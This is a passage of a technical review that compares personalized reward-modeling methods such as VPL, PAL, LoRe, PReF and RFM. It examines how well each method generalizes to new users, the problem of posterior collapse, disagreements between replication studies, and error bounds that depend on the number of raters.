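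VPL also doesn't check whether the chosen z explains the user's answers. Its encoder produces z in a single pass, and the resulting scores could contradict those answers. A model with reward features instead fits its weights to the new user's choices, so it reproduces them as well as its features allow. A large spread in z might serve as a warning, and Poddar and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using the distribution to spot rare users. With β at 0, there is little reason to expect the spread to be reliable.

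### Posterior collapse

VPL can fail even on familiar types if the reward model stops using z, a problem called posterior collapse. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) was the first paper to report it in a preference model, though it was already known in variational autoencoders, which VPL draws on.

Early in training, z is mostly noise because the encoder hasn't learned to extract anything from the user's answers. Meanwhile, the reward model can predict many choices from the text of the responses alone, so it learns to give z little weight. Once z no longer affects the predictions, the encoder influences only the KL penalty, and training pushes it to return the prior for every user, which minimizes that penalty. The system then works as an ordinary reward model that doesn't adapt to the user.

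Kim and Kim detect collapse by counting active units, the dimensions of z whose mean varies noticeably across users. They also reversed every choice a user had made and fed the result to the encoder. The mean of z changed sign in a healthy model but barely changed in a collapsed one, so the collapsed encoder barely distinguished between users with opposite preferences.

On UltraFeedback-P with four user types, none of the units in VPL's z were active at any of the three penalty weights tested, with either of two Llama 3 models. With the smaller model, VPL's accuracy was 57.0%, compared with 57.1% for the non-personalized baseline. With two user types, up to 91% of the units were active, but VPL scored 62.7% and the baseline 62.6%. So z can vary from user to user without improving the predictions.

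These figures are hard to reconcile with the original ones, where VPL led by 8 points on four types and by 25 or more on two. One difference is the data. Kim and Kim used about 28,000 training samples per type, and a baseline accuracy of 62% with two types is possible only if both types agree on many of the pairs. The reward model can do well on those pairs without z. The penalty may also contribute, since Kim and Kim always gave it a small positive weight. However, on two types VPL collapsed at the smallest weight they tried but not at the next one up, so lowering the penalty doesn't reliably prevent collapse. Larger language models may also reduce VPL's accuracy. On Pets, it fell from 99.7% with a 3-billion-parameter model to 75.3% with an 8-billion-parameter one. But in the original experiments Llama 2 7B did slightly better than the much smaller GPT-2, so size can't be the whole explanation.

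Kim and Kim's remedy, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), penalizes the encoder during training unless reversing a user's answers flips the sign of z's mean and leaves its spread unchanged. A second component reshapes the bell curve into a more flexible distribution, and a third adjusts how strongly z affects the score. With four user types and the smaller model, 82% of SPL's units were active and its accuracy was 61.6%, 4.5 points above the baseline. Reversing 25% of the preference pairs in the data barely changed these results. With only two to four answers per user, the gain shrank to 1.2 points, which matters because a new user is unlikely to answer many questions. SPL makes the encoder use information about users, but the results don't show that it can represent a new type, because the test users again belonged to the training types.

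### New users of familiar types

*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) directly compares seen and unseen users. It uses federated learning, in which each user's data stays on their device and only model updates and summary statistics go to a central server. Koo and colleagues trained on ten simulated devices, five holding comparisons about helpfulness and five about harmlessness, and tested on ten more with the same split. The encoder inferred z for the unseen devices from their local comparisons, with no further training.

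They then trained a language model on the resulting rewards and had GPT-4o compare its responses with those of a fixed reference model. The figures are therefore win rates for responses, not pairwise accuracies:

| Method | Helpfulness, seen | Helpfulness, unseen | Harmlessness, seen | Harmlessness, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedBiscuit (not personalized) | 47.3% | 47.6% | 79.3% | 78.4% |
| VPL, adapted to federated training | 56.2% | 49.3% | 83.8% | 75.2% |
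| FedVPA-GP (Koo and colleagues) | 65.3% | 63.2% | 94.3% | 91.2% |

VPL lost 7 to 9 points on unseen users, even though training had included users of the same types. Its lead on helpfulness nearly disappeared, and on harmlessness it fell behind the method that ignores differences between users. With only five training users of each type, the encoder had probably learned some peculiarities of those ten users as well as the types. The setting is harder than ordinary VPL because each user's device holds only a fragment of the data, and these are single figures without error bars. Still, they show that a good result for seen users need not carry over to other users with the same preferences.

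FedVPA-GP lost only 2 or 3 points. It replaces the standard prior with a mixture of the distributions that other devices have produced, so a device with little data can use information from similar ones. It also pulls each training user towards one of two prototypes, fixed points in the space of z that training keeps well apart. Koo and colleagues chose two because they knew the data contained two types of user. The prototypes should help with a new user of either type, but they could make predictions worse for a user of a third type, because training has arranged the whole space around the first two.

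### P3L: a new user without annotator identities

All these systems train on choices grouped by person, but many datasets don't record who made which choice. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) describe Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning (P3L), a method that doesn't need this information. They tested it on simulated driving and robot tasks, not on language.

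An encoder first turns each trajectory (a recording of what the car or robot did) into a vector. It learns by matching two copies of the same trajectory that have different parts masked, which requires no preference labels. For every labelled pair, P3L subtracts the vector of the rejected trajectory from that of the preferred one. It then pools these differences across users and applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which they vary most. It keeps each direction and its opposite, because one user may like what another dislikes.

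A new user's reward is a weighted sum of the scores along these directions. The weights come from the user's answers:

weight of direction i ∝ exp(average log-probability of the answers under direction i)

If one direction gives the answers a typical probability of 0.8 and its opposite gives them 0.2, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Because the formula uses an average, extra answers make the weights more reliable but not more extreme. The formula also accepts any number of answers, whereas Kalra and colleagues had to train a separate copy of their control version of VPL for each number. The language version of VPL already accepted between two and eight. They also report collapse in VPL, but they describe a numerical failure in which the mean of z became undefined during training.

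For the test on new users, they trained on all the simulated users but one and then gave the system 30 answers from the user left out. This is the kind of split that the original VPL experiments lacked. Pairwise accuracy was as follows:

| User left out of training | VPL | P3L, no identities | P3L, with identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, goal 1 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| Robot arm, goal 2 | 33% | 100% | 100% |
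| Robot arm, goal 3 | 0% | 77% | 100% |
| Robot arm, goal 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Driving, high speed | 0% | 74% | 68% |
| Driving, right-hand lane | 68% | 90% | 92% |
| Driving, no collisions | 60% | 70% | 84% |

VPL's two scores of 0% are more informative than scores near chance would be. Getting every pair wrong means that the model consistently applied the opposite of the new user's preference. We would expect this if the encoder had placed the new user with a training user who had opposite aims.

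The comparison is still weaker than it looks. VPL had already done poorly on familiar users in the robot-arm task, with 52.0% accuracy against 54.7% for a non-personalized model, so its poor results on new users can't be attributed to the users being new. Kalra and colleagues give no non-personalized baseline for the left-out users, and each figure comes from only 10 or 15 test pairs, repeated over five training runs. Higher accuracy also didn't always produce the desired behaviour. In the hardest kitchen task, which involved familiar users only, P3L without identities predicted 72% of choices, but robots trained on its rewards completed the user's preferred task about 5% of the time.

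P3L's own results on left-out users are encouraging, but those users were somewhat similar to the training users. The robot-arm users differ only in which of four goals the arm should reach, and some of the goals are opposites, such as left and right. Kalra and colleagues used two PCA directions for this task. P3L can therefore describe a user who wants the left goal by reversing a direction it learned from users who wanted the right one. The learned directions might not describe a user who wanted the arm to move slowly, whichever goal it was heading for.

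## PAL and LoRe: accuracy for known and new users on the same datasets

P3L describes a new user as a weighted mixture of directions found in earlier users' choices. PAL and LoRe apply the same idea to language. Three research groups have compared both systems with VPL and a non-personalized baseline on largely the same public datasets. Bose and colleagues made the first comparison and found that LoRe had a large lead on new users. The other two groups repeated the comparison in 2026 and found that most of this lead disappeared.

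### Placing a new user

PAL, the system of Chen and colleagues, builds on the ideal point model, an idea from 1950s psychology. Each response has a position in a space, each user has a favourite position, and the user tends to choose whichever response is closer to it. Finding every person's favourite position separately would take many comparisons, so PAL learns K prototype points that all users share. A user's ideal point, a, is a mixture of these prototypes, with weights that cannot be negative and must sum to 1:

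a = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

distance(response) = ‖f(prompt, response) − f(a)‖²

Here f is a network that learns which differences between responses matter to people. A smaller distance means a better response. For a new user, PAL keeps f and the prototypes fixed and fits only the weights.

Suppose the space is a line from terse to detailed, with prototypes at 0 and 10, and f leaves positions unchanged. A new user prefers a response at 6 to one at 10, so the user's ideal point is probably below 8. The user then prefers the response at 6 to one at 2, which puts the ideal point above 4. The midpoint of that range, 6, corresponds to weights of 0.4 on the first prototype and 0.6 on the second. No mixture of the two prototypes can reach 12, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalize to users outside the region its prototypes span.

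This version is called PAL-A. In PAL-B, the ideal also depends on the prompt, so the same user can want brevity in some conversations and detail in others.

LoRe, short for low-rank reward modeling, replaces the prototypes with B shared reward functions:

r(prompt, response) = w₁R₁(prompt, response) + … + w_B R_B(prompt, response)

Bose and colleagues point out that PAL-B is a special case of this formula. Their version is simpler. A ready-made reward model represents each response as 4,096 numbers, and each shared function is a weighted sum of them. Training fits the shared functions and the seen users' weights together, so for a new user only that user's weights have to be fitted to their few choices.

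A new user makes three choices, and the two functions are detail and brevity, as in the earlier example. The table shows how much higher the chosen response scored than the rejected one, where w is the user's weight on detail and 1 − w is the weight on brevity.

| Choice | Detail | Brevity | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −1 | 3w − 1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | 2w − 1 |
| 3 | −1 | +2 | 2 − 3w |

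With equal weights, the Bradley–Terry penalties for the three choices add up to 1.64. With all the weight on detail, the total is 1.75, because the third choice is then very unlikely under the model. The total is lowest, at 1.54, when the weight on detail is about 0.7. If a later response scores 2 points higher on detail than the other response and 2 points lower on brevity, its reward is 0.8 higher, and the model predicts that this user will choose it with probability 0.69.

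### The first comparison

Bose and colleagues gave every system the same frozen 4,096-number representations and averaged the results over 20 random splits of the users.

- **PRISM.** They split 1,286 participants into 643 seen and 643 unseen users. Each user supplied fewer than four comparisons on average for training or adaptation.
- **PersonalLLM.** There were 1,000 simulated users in each group. Seen users supplied 45 comparisons each and unseen users 9.
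- **Reddit TL;DR.** Only 40 workers had made enough comparisons, so each group had 20. Seen users supplied 100 or 150 comparisons and unseen users 50.

The table gives pairwise accuracy for seen users, then unseen users. The PersonalLLM results are for its middle level of diversity, and the TL;DR results are for 100 comparisons per seen user.

| System | PRISM | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
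| Non-personalized baseline | 64.0 / 61.0 | 87.8 / 87.2 | 60.0 / 60.0 |
| VPL | 64.6 / 58.2 | 93.9 / 84.1 | 63.6 / 62.1 |
| PAL | 70.8 / 59.0 | 86.1 / 87.1 | 64.1 / 64.9 |
| LoRe | 71.0 / 71.0 | 94.6 / 93.6 | 65.0 / 66.2 |

On PRISM, LoRe beat the baseline by 10 points for users from whom it had fewer than four comparisons, while VPL and PAL did worse than the baseline. The gaps on TL;DR were small for every system. Bose and colleagues conclude that VPL and PAL work for a few dozen users but do not scale to large populations, whereas LoRe does.

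There are reasons to doubt this reading. LoRe reports results from its own runs of the competing systems, using hyperparameters from the original VPL and PAL code that may not suit these datasets. The parameter counts it lists also suggest that it used PAL-A, which was by far the weaker version of PAL on frozen representations in Chen and colleagues' own tests.

VPL's 9.8-point gap on PersonalLLM is also suspicious because it appears only at the middle level of diversity, and a real weakness with new users would probably appear at the highest and lowest levels too. VPL scored 86.4% for seen users and 86.5% for unseen ones when users' tastes were most varied, and 92.0% and 92.8% when their tastes were most alike.

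Even a large accuracy gap between seen and unseen users on PersonalLLM would be hard to interpret, because seen users supplied five times as many comparisons. The unseen users are new mixtures of the same ten reward models, so LoRe's 93.6% is evidence about new users whose preferences resemble those seen in training. The dataset also pairs each user's highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, so the test leaves out pairs with similar scores.

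On PRISM, the ready-made reward model scored 58.8% on seen users and 57.3% on unseen ones, although it had trained on neither group. This gap is odd because random halves averaged over 20 splits should give nearly equal scores.

### Two repetitions

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed almost the same procedure on PRISM and TL;DR, with 20 random splits and apparently the same ready-made reward model. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) used all three datasets but fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, instead of freezing the representations. Each cell again gives accuracy for seen users, then unseen users. TL;DR has 100 comparisons per seen user.

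| System | PRISM, Cai and colleagues | PRISM, Lee and colleagues | TL;DR, Cai and colleagues | TL;DR, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-personalized baseline | 64.3 / 64.2 | 60.0 / 60.2 | 67.8 / 67.8 | 59.9 / 59.0 |
| VPL | 64.6 / 64.0 | 59.6 / 58.8 | 67.6 / 67.7 | 58.6 / 57.5 |
| PAL | 61.7 / 61.4 | 60.8 / 60.8 | 65.8 / 65.9 | 60.4 / 59.1 |
| LoRe | 63.0 / 63.1 | 60.4 / 59.7 | 68.1 / 68.6 | 61.6 / 61.0 |

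In the first comparison, PAL and LoRe both scored about 71% on seen users, but PAL dropped 11.8 points on new users, and LoRe led it there by 10 points. On PRISM, neither came close to 71%. PAL's gap between seen and new users was 0.3 points or less, and LoRe trailed PAL on new users by 1.1 points in one study and 0.5 in the other. PRISM has so few comparisons per person that the systems seem to have learned little about any individual, which would give them little advantage on seen users over new ones.

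LoRe's lead on TL;DR for unseen users shrank from 6.2 points to 0.8 and 2.0 in the two repetitions. With 150 comparisons per seen user, the lead fell from 2.4 points to 0.6 in both. Some benefit may have remained because TL;DR's new users supplied 50 comparisons each, at least five times as many as PRISM's. On PersonalLLM at the highest diversity, Lee and colleagues found LoRe 1.9 points below the baseline for unseen users, whereas Bose and colleagues had found it 6.9 points above.

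The published descriptions do not explain the disagreement, but the two groups probably prepared the data or formatted the text differently. Even the ready-made reward model, which neither group trained, scored about 57% on TL;DR in the first comparison and 62.6% when Cai and colleagues ran it.

All three groups were promoting their own systems, so they may not have tuned the others well. But Cai and Lee had nothing to gain from a strong non-personalized baseline, since it makes their own improvements look smaller. It is therefore safer to rely on their results for PRISM, and LoRe's 71.0% accuracy on new users should not be treated as established.

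### PAL's 36% lead on new users

Chen and colleagues reported that PAL scored 91.6% on TL;DR's unseen users, far above the 64.9% in the comparison by Bose and colleagues. Chen and colleagues describe PAL as 36% more accurate than the previous best method, P-DPO, which trains a personalized language model directly on users' choices. The 36% is a difference in percentage points, as P-DPO scored about 55%.

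Most of the difference comes from the labels. PAL kept TL;DR's posts and summaries but replaced the workers' choices with a rule about length. It assigned most of the ten workers in the training data a preference for longer summaries and the rest a preference for shorter ones. It then assigned the same two preferences to 31 new workers, 70% of them to longer summaries. The model had two prototypes, and each new user supplied ten comparisons to show which length they preferred. LoRe used the workers' actual choices, which are much harder to predict. PAL's first preprint also tested on actual choices and reported an accuracy of about 59%.

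The previous best method, P-DPO, was also a weak baseline for this test. Chen and colleagues note that it treats all new users alike, so it could not use the ten comparisons. Always choosing the longer summary would be right for about 70% of the new users, while P-DPO reached 55%. PAL's advantage over that non-personalized rule was therefore about 20 points, compared with 36 over P-DPO.

The version of PAL mattered as well. These are its results with ten comparisons per new user:

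| Version | Seen users | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| PAL-A, frozen language model | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| PAL-A, fine-tuned language model | 90.0% | 73.4% |
| PAL-B, frozen language model | 79.5% | 74.9% |
| PAL-B, fine-tuned language model | 92.8% | 91.6% |

The fine-tuned PAL-A was more than 16 points less accurate on new users than on known ones, even though its training had covered both possible preferences. Training on users with a given preference does not guarantee that a model will recognize that preference in a new user, as VPL's losses in federated training also suggested.

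### What more answers add

If a system is learning about a user, its accuracy should rise as that user answers more questions. Bose and colleagues found that LoRe's accuracy rose on all three datasets, while PAL and VPL improved little. The vectors that PAL and VPL produced for a user barely changed with more answers. Cai and colleagues, by contrast, found that every method they tested improved with more answers, that VPL did well throughout, and that LoRe made noticeable gains only once it had many answers.

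On the length-based version of TL;DR, the best version of PAL reached 91.6% accuracy with ten comparisons per user and 92.0% with a hundred. The extra comparisons hardly helped because there was only one fact to learn about each user, and ten were enough to learn it.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a system called PReF, uses a richer set of simulated tastes. It defines seven attributes, such as length, each with two opposite traits. Each simulated user has two traits that do not contradict each other, and the 84 possible pairs make 84 users. A user left out of training is therefore a new combination of traits seen in training, which is a harder case than a copy of a training user.

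| Answers from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

According to the paper's text, these figures measure how well the reward model classifies preferences, but according to the table's caption, they are win rates for generated responses. Either way, VPL did well on the new combinations after five answers and then stopped improving. Its encoder has to process all the answers in a single pass, whereas PReF refits its weights each time.

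### PReF: choosing the next question

PReF's reward has the same form as LoRe's, but its weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. A penalty discourages extreme weights. A negative weight lets PReF represent a user who dislikes what a shared function rewards, without learning a second function for the opposite taste.

Shenfeld and colleagues also adapt the questions to each person. After each answer, PReF finds the most uncertain combination of weights and has a language model write two responses that differ mainly along it. If the first answers settle how much a user cares about length, the next pair may differ in formality. PReF did as well with 15 questions chosen this way as with more than 40 random ones. VPL's selection method, by contrast, gives every user the same questions.

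Shenfeld and colleagues then tested PReF on real people, which is unusual in this field. They recruited 28 volunteers and used the reward functions learned from simulated users. Each volunteer compared two responses to each of 30 prompts. PReF learned from the first 15 choices, and the last 15 were between a personalized response and GPT-4o's ordinary one. The volunteers chose the personalized response 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

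These volunteers were further from the training data than any random half of a dataset, so the result is encouraging. But the experiment had no control in which PReF picked responses using one set of weights for everyone, so some of the 67% may reflect changes most people would have liked.

PReF did much worse when Lee and colleagues ran it on PersonalLLM. At the highest diversity, it scored 94.4% on seen users and 81.1% on unseen ones, the latter 9.4 points below the non-personalized baseline. The new users came with nine comparisons already chosen, so PReF could not choose its questions. It also works best when many users judge the same pairs of responses, because its training starts by finding patterns in a table of each user's judgement of each pair. For that reason, Shenfeld and colleagues could not use PRISM's own ratings and instead had language models generate 50 simulated judgements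 per prompt.

### Meta reward modeling and the worst-served users

Fitting weights to three or four choices can easily go wrong, since one careless answer may pull them a long way. Cai and colleagues try to reduce this risk by learning a good starting point. Their method, meta reward modeling (MRM), rehearses the arrival of a new user throughout training:

1. Take a training user and set aside 10% of that person's comparisons.
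2. Start from a shared set of weights and adjust them once to fit the comparisons set aside.
3. Test the adjusted weights on the other 90%.
4. Change the starting weights and the shared reward functions so that the same adjustment would have worked better.

A genuinely new user gets the same treatment, one or a few adjustments from the learned starting point.

On unseen users, MRM scored 64.9% on PRISM and 69.0% on TL;DR with older embeddings, which the baseline apparently also used. The baseline scored 64.2% and 67.8%, so MRM led by 0.7 and 1.2 points. With embeddings from a newer reward model, MRM reached 65.2% and 69.6%.

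Even this small lead may have little to do with personalization. MRM uses two shared functions. With only one, a positive weight would rescale the scores without changing their order, so the model would rank responses the same way for everyone. Cai and colleagues report that going from one function to two improved accuracy only slightly, and that adding more made no noticeable difference. The lead may instead come from the rehearsal procedure producing better shared functions.

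MRM also gives extra weight in training to users it predicts badly. In each batch, a user's loss counts for more the further it lies above the median. A loss 0.5 above the median gets a weight of 0.73, and one 0.5 below gets 0.27. Cai and colleagues then ranked PRISM's unseen users by accuracy and averaged the lowest groups:

| Unseen PRISM users | MRM | Without extra weight for hard users | Without rehearsal |
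|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 37.9% | 37.2% | 36.1% |
| Worst 20% | 43.9% | 43.5% | 41.9% |
| Worst 50% | 53.2% | 52.7% | 51.4% |
| All | 64.9% | 64.5% | 63.1% |

Accuracy for the worst tenth of new users is 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing, but chance could explain this because each PRISM participant supplies only a handful of test comparisons. Suppose every user had a true accuracy of 65% and nine test comparisons, about the average in Lee and colleagues' version of the dataset. Chance alone would then put the worst tenth of users at about 37% and the worst half at about 53%, almost exactly the figures in the table. Cai and colleagues take the 38% as a sign that these users have atypical preferences, but the results give no clear evidence that PRISM contains a group of new users whose preferences the model systematically mispredicts. Finding such a group would take many more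 comparisons per person.

### Allowing for doubt about a new user

Lee and colleagues' own system, variational reward factorization (VRF), combines VPL's encoder with shared reward functions. The encoder represents each user by a mean and a spread. VRF represents each shared function the same way and sets the user's weight on it by how closely the two match. It can therefore compute a new user's weights in a single pass, without fitting. When the functions with large weights for a user disagree about a pair of responses, VRF moves its predicted probability that the user prefers one of them closer to 50%.

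On unseen users, VRF beat the non-personalized baseline by 4.6 points on the most diverse version of PersonalLLM (95.1% against 90.5%). On data from real people, it led by only 1.4 points on PRISM (61.6% against 60.2%) and 2.0 points on TL;DR with 150 comparisons per seen user (62.4% against 60.4%). These are among the best results for new users in the repeated comparisons, and they suggest that knowing a few of a real person's choices currently improves predictions by a point or two at most.

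VRF was also better calibrated than the baseline, except on TL;DR with 150 comparisons per seen user. A model is well calibrated if the choices it predicts with 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. On PRISM, with seen and unseen users together, the average calibration error was 2.7 percentage points for VRF and 8.4 for the baseline. On TL;DR, it was 7.6 for VRF and 13.5 for the baseline with 100 comparisons per seen user, but with 150 VRF's error was slightly higher, at 12.2 compared with 11.6.

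VRF's lead over PAL, the next best system on PRISM's new users, was largest when each user had supplied just one comparison. One comparison gives very little information about a person's tastes, so much of that lead probably comes from what VRF learned about PRISM's participants in general.

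## The reward-feature model: how many and which training raters a new user requires

Personalized systems may gain so little on real new users partly because the features learned in training don't capture what those users care about. The features come from the people who labelled the training data, so the number of raters and how much they differed both matter. Barreto and colleagues studied both with their reward-feature model (RFM), which has the same linear form as LoRe.

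### Why fitting a new user is easy

RFM learns d features, and each user has a weight for each, w₁ to w_d. As in PReF, the weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) starts from LoRe's version of this linear form, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) applies it to generated images.

With the features frozen, each of a new user's choices reduces to a short list of numbers, Δ, which records how much higher the chosen response scored than the rejected one on each feature. The Bradley–Terry penalty for that choice is

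ln(1 + exp(−(w₁Δ₁ + … + w_dΔ_d)))

This penalty is convex in the weights, meaning that the penalty halfway between any two settings of the weights is never higher than the average of the penalties at those settings. The total over all the user's choices is a sum of these penalties, so it is also convex and has no separate dips where the fitting could get stuck. A procedure that keeps moving downhill therefore approaches the lowest total from any starting point. In the three-choice example for LoRe, the total was lowest near a weight of 0.7.

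Fitting a new user's weights is a convex problem, but training is not, because it learns the features and the raters' weights together and the reward multiplies one by the other. Even for the new user, the weights with the lowest penalty may be wrong, because with 32 features and ten comparisons, many different sets of weights can usually fit all ten choices.

*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a range of plausible weights instead of a single set, and uses the weights to merge several language models, each specialized in one reward. In simulations, intervals designed to contain the true weight 90% of the time did so 88.9% of the time with 10 comparisons and 89.2% with 25. The simulated users followed the method's own assumptions, so the result shows that the intervals are well calibrated when the list of rewards is complete. The intervals do not show how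 much weight a user puts on something missing from the list.

### An error bound that depends on the number of raters

Suppose m raters each label n pairs. Let L_S be a model's average loss on those labels, and L_D its expected loss over the whole population of users. In their Proposition 1, Barreto and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|L_D − L_S| ≤ (1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

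- **δ** is the accepted chance that the bound fails.
- **W** is the within-rater variance: how much the loss varies from pair to pair for the same person, averaged over people.
- **B** is the between-rater variance: how much people's average losses differ from one another.

The bound applies to the Bradley–Terry loss, capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, rather than to accuracy.

Two labels from the same rater both reflect that person's tastes, so they are not independent evidence about the population. The proof therefore treats each rater's average loss as a single observation, with variance W/n + B. More labels per rater reduce only W/n, while averaging over m independent raters divides the whole variance by m. Bernstein's inequality, a standard result on how far an average is likely to fall from its expected value, then gives the bound.

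Take δ = 0.05, W = 0.05 and B = 0.02, which makes g about 3.69. For 20 raters with 200 labels each, the bound is (1/60) × [3.69 + √(13.61 + 26.89)], or 0.168. The table compares other ways of collecting labels:

| Raters | Labels per rater | Total labels | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 0.168 |
| 20 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.167 |
| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 0.025 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.012 |

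With 20 raters, even unlimited labels lower the bound by less than 0.001. The developer would then know those 20 people's average losses exactly, but not how well they represent everyone else. Spreading the original 4,000 labels over 400 people makes the bound almost seven times smaller.

The bound exaggerates this effect. If B were 0, unlimited labels from 20 raters would remove the error, but the bound would still be 0.123. A rough normal approximation, 1.96 × √((W/n + B)/m), gives a likely error of 0.062 for 20 raters with 200 labels each and 0.015 for 400 raters with 10 labels each. By that estimate, the larger group reduces the error by a factor of about four.

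Proposition 1 also applies only to a single classifier chosen before anyone has looked at the labels. Training picks a classifier because it fits the labels, so its loss on them is usually lower than its loss on new data. A second bound accounts for this by replacing g with a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different classifiers training could have picked. For language, the paper's general estimate of that number is so large that the bound has no practical use.

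Barreto and colleagues also give an explicit bound for a simpler case, logistic regression on fixed embeddings. One of its terms is 3 × √(ln(6/δ) / 2m), which equals 1.04 for 20 raters at δ = 0.05. The loss can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative at that size. With 400 raters the term falls to 0.23. The theory supports recruiting more raters but doesn't establish how many are enough.

The bound also doesn't settle how many labels each rater should supply. It is smallest with one label per rater, and Barreto and colleagues suggest going in that direction where feasible. But a single comparison gives very little information about a rater's weights, which RFM has to estimate to learn its features. The best division of a labelling budget for a personalized model is probably somewhere between one label from each of many raters and many labels from each of a few.

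### Thirteen hidden preferences

Barreto and colleagues simulated raters on UltraFeedback so that they could control how many there were and how much they disagreed. Each simulated user likes or dislikes each of 13 text properties, including average word length, the share of adverbs, how often the response alliterates, and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. To score a response, the measurements of liked properties are added and those of disliked properties are subtracted, and the user prefers the response with the higher total.

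RFM was not given these measurements and had to learn its own features from the raters' choices, starting from Gemma 1.1 2B, a small Google language model. The standard setting had 60 raters, each with a 70% chance of liking any given property, and 500 new users drawn in the same way. At those odds, about 5% of new users would have exactly the same tastes as one of the raters, so most of the test users were new combinations of familiar likes and dislikes, as in PReF's simulations.

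The non-personalized baseline predicted 62.6% of the new users' choices. RFM, with 32 features, did as follows:

| Comparisons from the new user | RFM accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

With five comparisons or fewer, RFM did worse than a model that ignored the user. This is probably because nothing in RFM's fitting procedure pulls a new user's weights toward those of a typical rater, so a few answers can produce extreme or arbitrary weights. Real data can be this sparse. In LoRe's test, PRISM's participants supplied fewer than four comparisons each on average.

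To address this, the model in *Personalize at Test Time* splits each user's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal deviation, and penalizes large deviations. A user who has made few choices should then get roughly the average person's scores.

RFM's jump of nearly 12 points between five and ten comparisons is surprisingly abrupt, and the paper doesn't explain it. The figure for 30 comparisons is also uncertain, with a 99% confidence interval of about 8 points either way. Even so, the results clearly show that about ten comparisons were enough for RFM to beat the baseline comfortably, and that going from 30 to 90 added little.

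Accuracy on new users rose as the number of training raters increased from 20 to 100. Accuracy on the training raters themselves tended to fall, because one set of features had to fit more people. Both results agree with the theory. However, Barreto and colleagues lengthened training in proportion to the number of raters, so the 100 raters supplied about five times as many labels in total as the 20. The experiment therefore doesn't test the bound's most useful prediction, that a fixed number of labels works better when it comes from more people.

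Labels were also far more plentiful than they would be with real people. In the standard setting, training used about 192,000 simulated choices, or 3,200 per rater, whereas LoRe's seen users supplied at most 150 each.

If each property has a 50% chance of being liked, likes and dislikes cancel out across the population, and no single score can beat chance on new users. As users disagreed more and the odds approached 50%, the baseline became less accurate, while RFM with at least 32 features lost little accuracy.

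**Raters unlike the users.** In another test, the new users had a 65% chance of liking each property, while the odds for the training raters varied. The mismatch hurt both models, but the baseline much more. The baseline's predictions depend on the raters' average taste, which is of little use when the new users' average differs. RFM learns only the features from the raters and learns the new user's likes and dislikes from that user's own comparisons. This is good evidence that RFM can serve people whose tastes differ from the raters', provided that both groups care about the same properties, as they did in this test (13 in all).

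Barreto and colleagues also tested RFM at choosing responses, after giving it 30 comparisons from each new user. They generated 40 responses to each prompt with two larger Gemma models, then used RFM and the baseline to score up to 40 of them and took each model's top-scoring response. RFM's choice was better under the users' own formulas more often than the baseline's was, and its advantage grew with the number of responses to choose from.

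### Features learned without telling raters apart

RFM's advantage could come from its features or from how easily a new user's weights can be fitted. To separate the two, Barreto and colleagues froze all of the trained baseline except its last layer, which they fitted separately for each new user. This is the same convex procedure that RFM uses, but the baseline's 1,024 features were learned from pooled choices, without any record of who made them. The researchers also tested a non-linear design from earlier work, which retrains a small network along with the new users' weights.

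| Method | Comparisons per new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-personalized baseline | None | 62.6% |
| Baseline with a personal last layer | 10 | 62.9% |
| Non-linear, three layers | 10 | 55.4% |
| Non-linear, three layers | 100 | 57.1% |
| Non-linear, five layers | 10 | 52.4% |
| Non-linear, five layers | 100 | 56.2% |
| RFM | 10 | 70.5% |

A personal last layer added almost nothing. If half the raters like alliteration and half dislike it, detecting alliteration doesn't help a model predict their pooled choices, so the model has no alliteration feature to weight for a new user who loves it. Training with rater identities makes the feature useful, because alliteration then helps predict what each rater will choose.

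All these models used the same learning rate, and Barreto and colleagues did little tuning. A different rate might have suited 1,024 weights better than RFM's 32. The result still suggests a possible weakness in LoRe. LoRe uses rater identities to learn its shared functions, but those functions can use only the information its frozen representations have kept.

The non-linear models probably had too many parameters to fit. They stayed below the baseline even with 100 comparisons per user, which supports using a simple linear form when there is little data from a new user.

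RFM showed no such advantage over VPL on the data from the original VPL experiments, which had four user types. With two to eight comparisons per user, RFM scored 61.6%, compared with VPL's reported 61.5%. The two test procedures differed slightly, and neither included a new type of user.

Barreto and colleagues also tested two general-purpose language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Each was given ten of a new user's past choices in its prompt and had to predict another, and both performed at about chance. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the predictions reflected the models' own standards of quality, which have little to do with properties such as the share of vowels. They also simulated a user who always chose the response that GPT-4 had rated more helpful. Gemini correctly predicted 63.4% of this user's choices with no examples and 62.0% with ten, so the examples didn't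 help with this user either.

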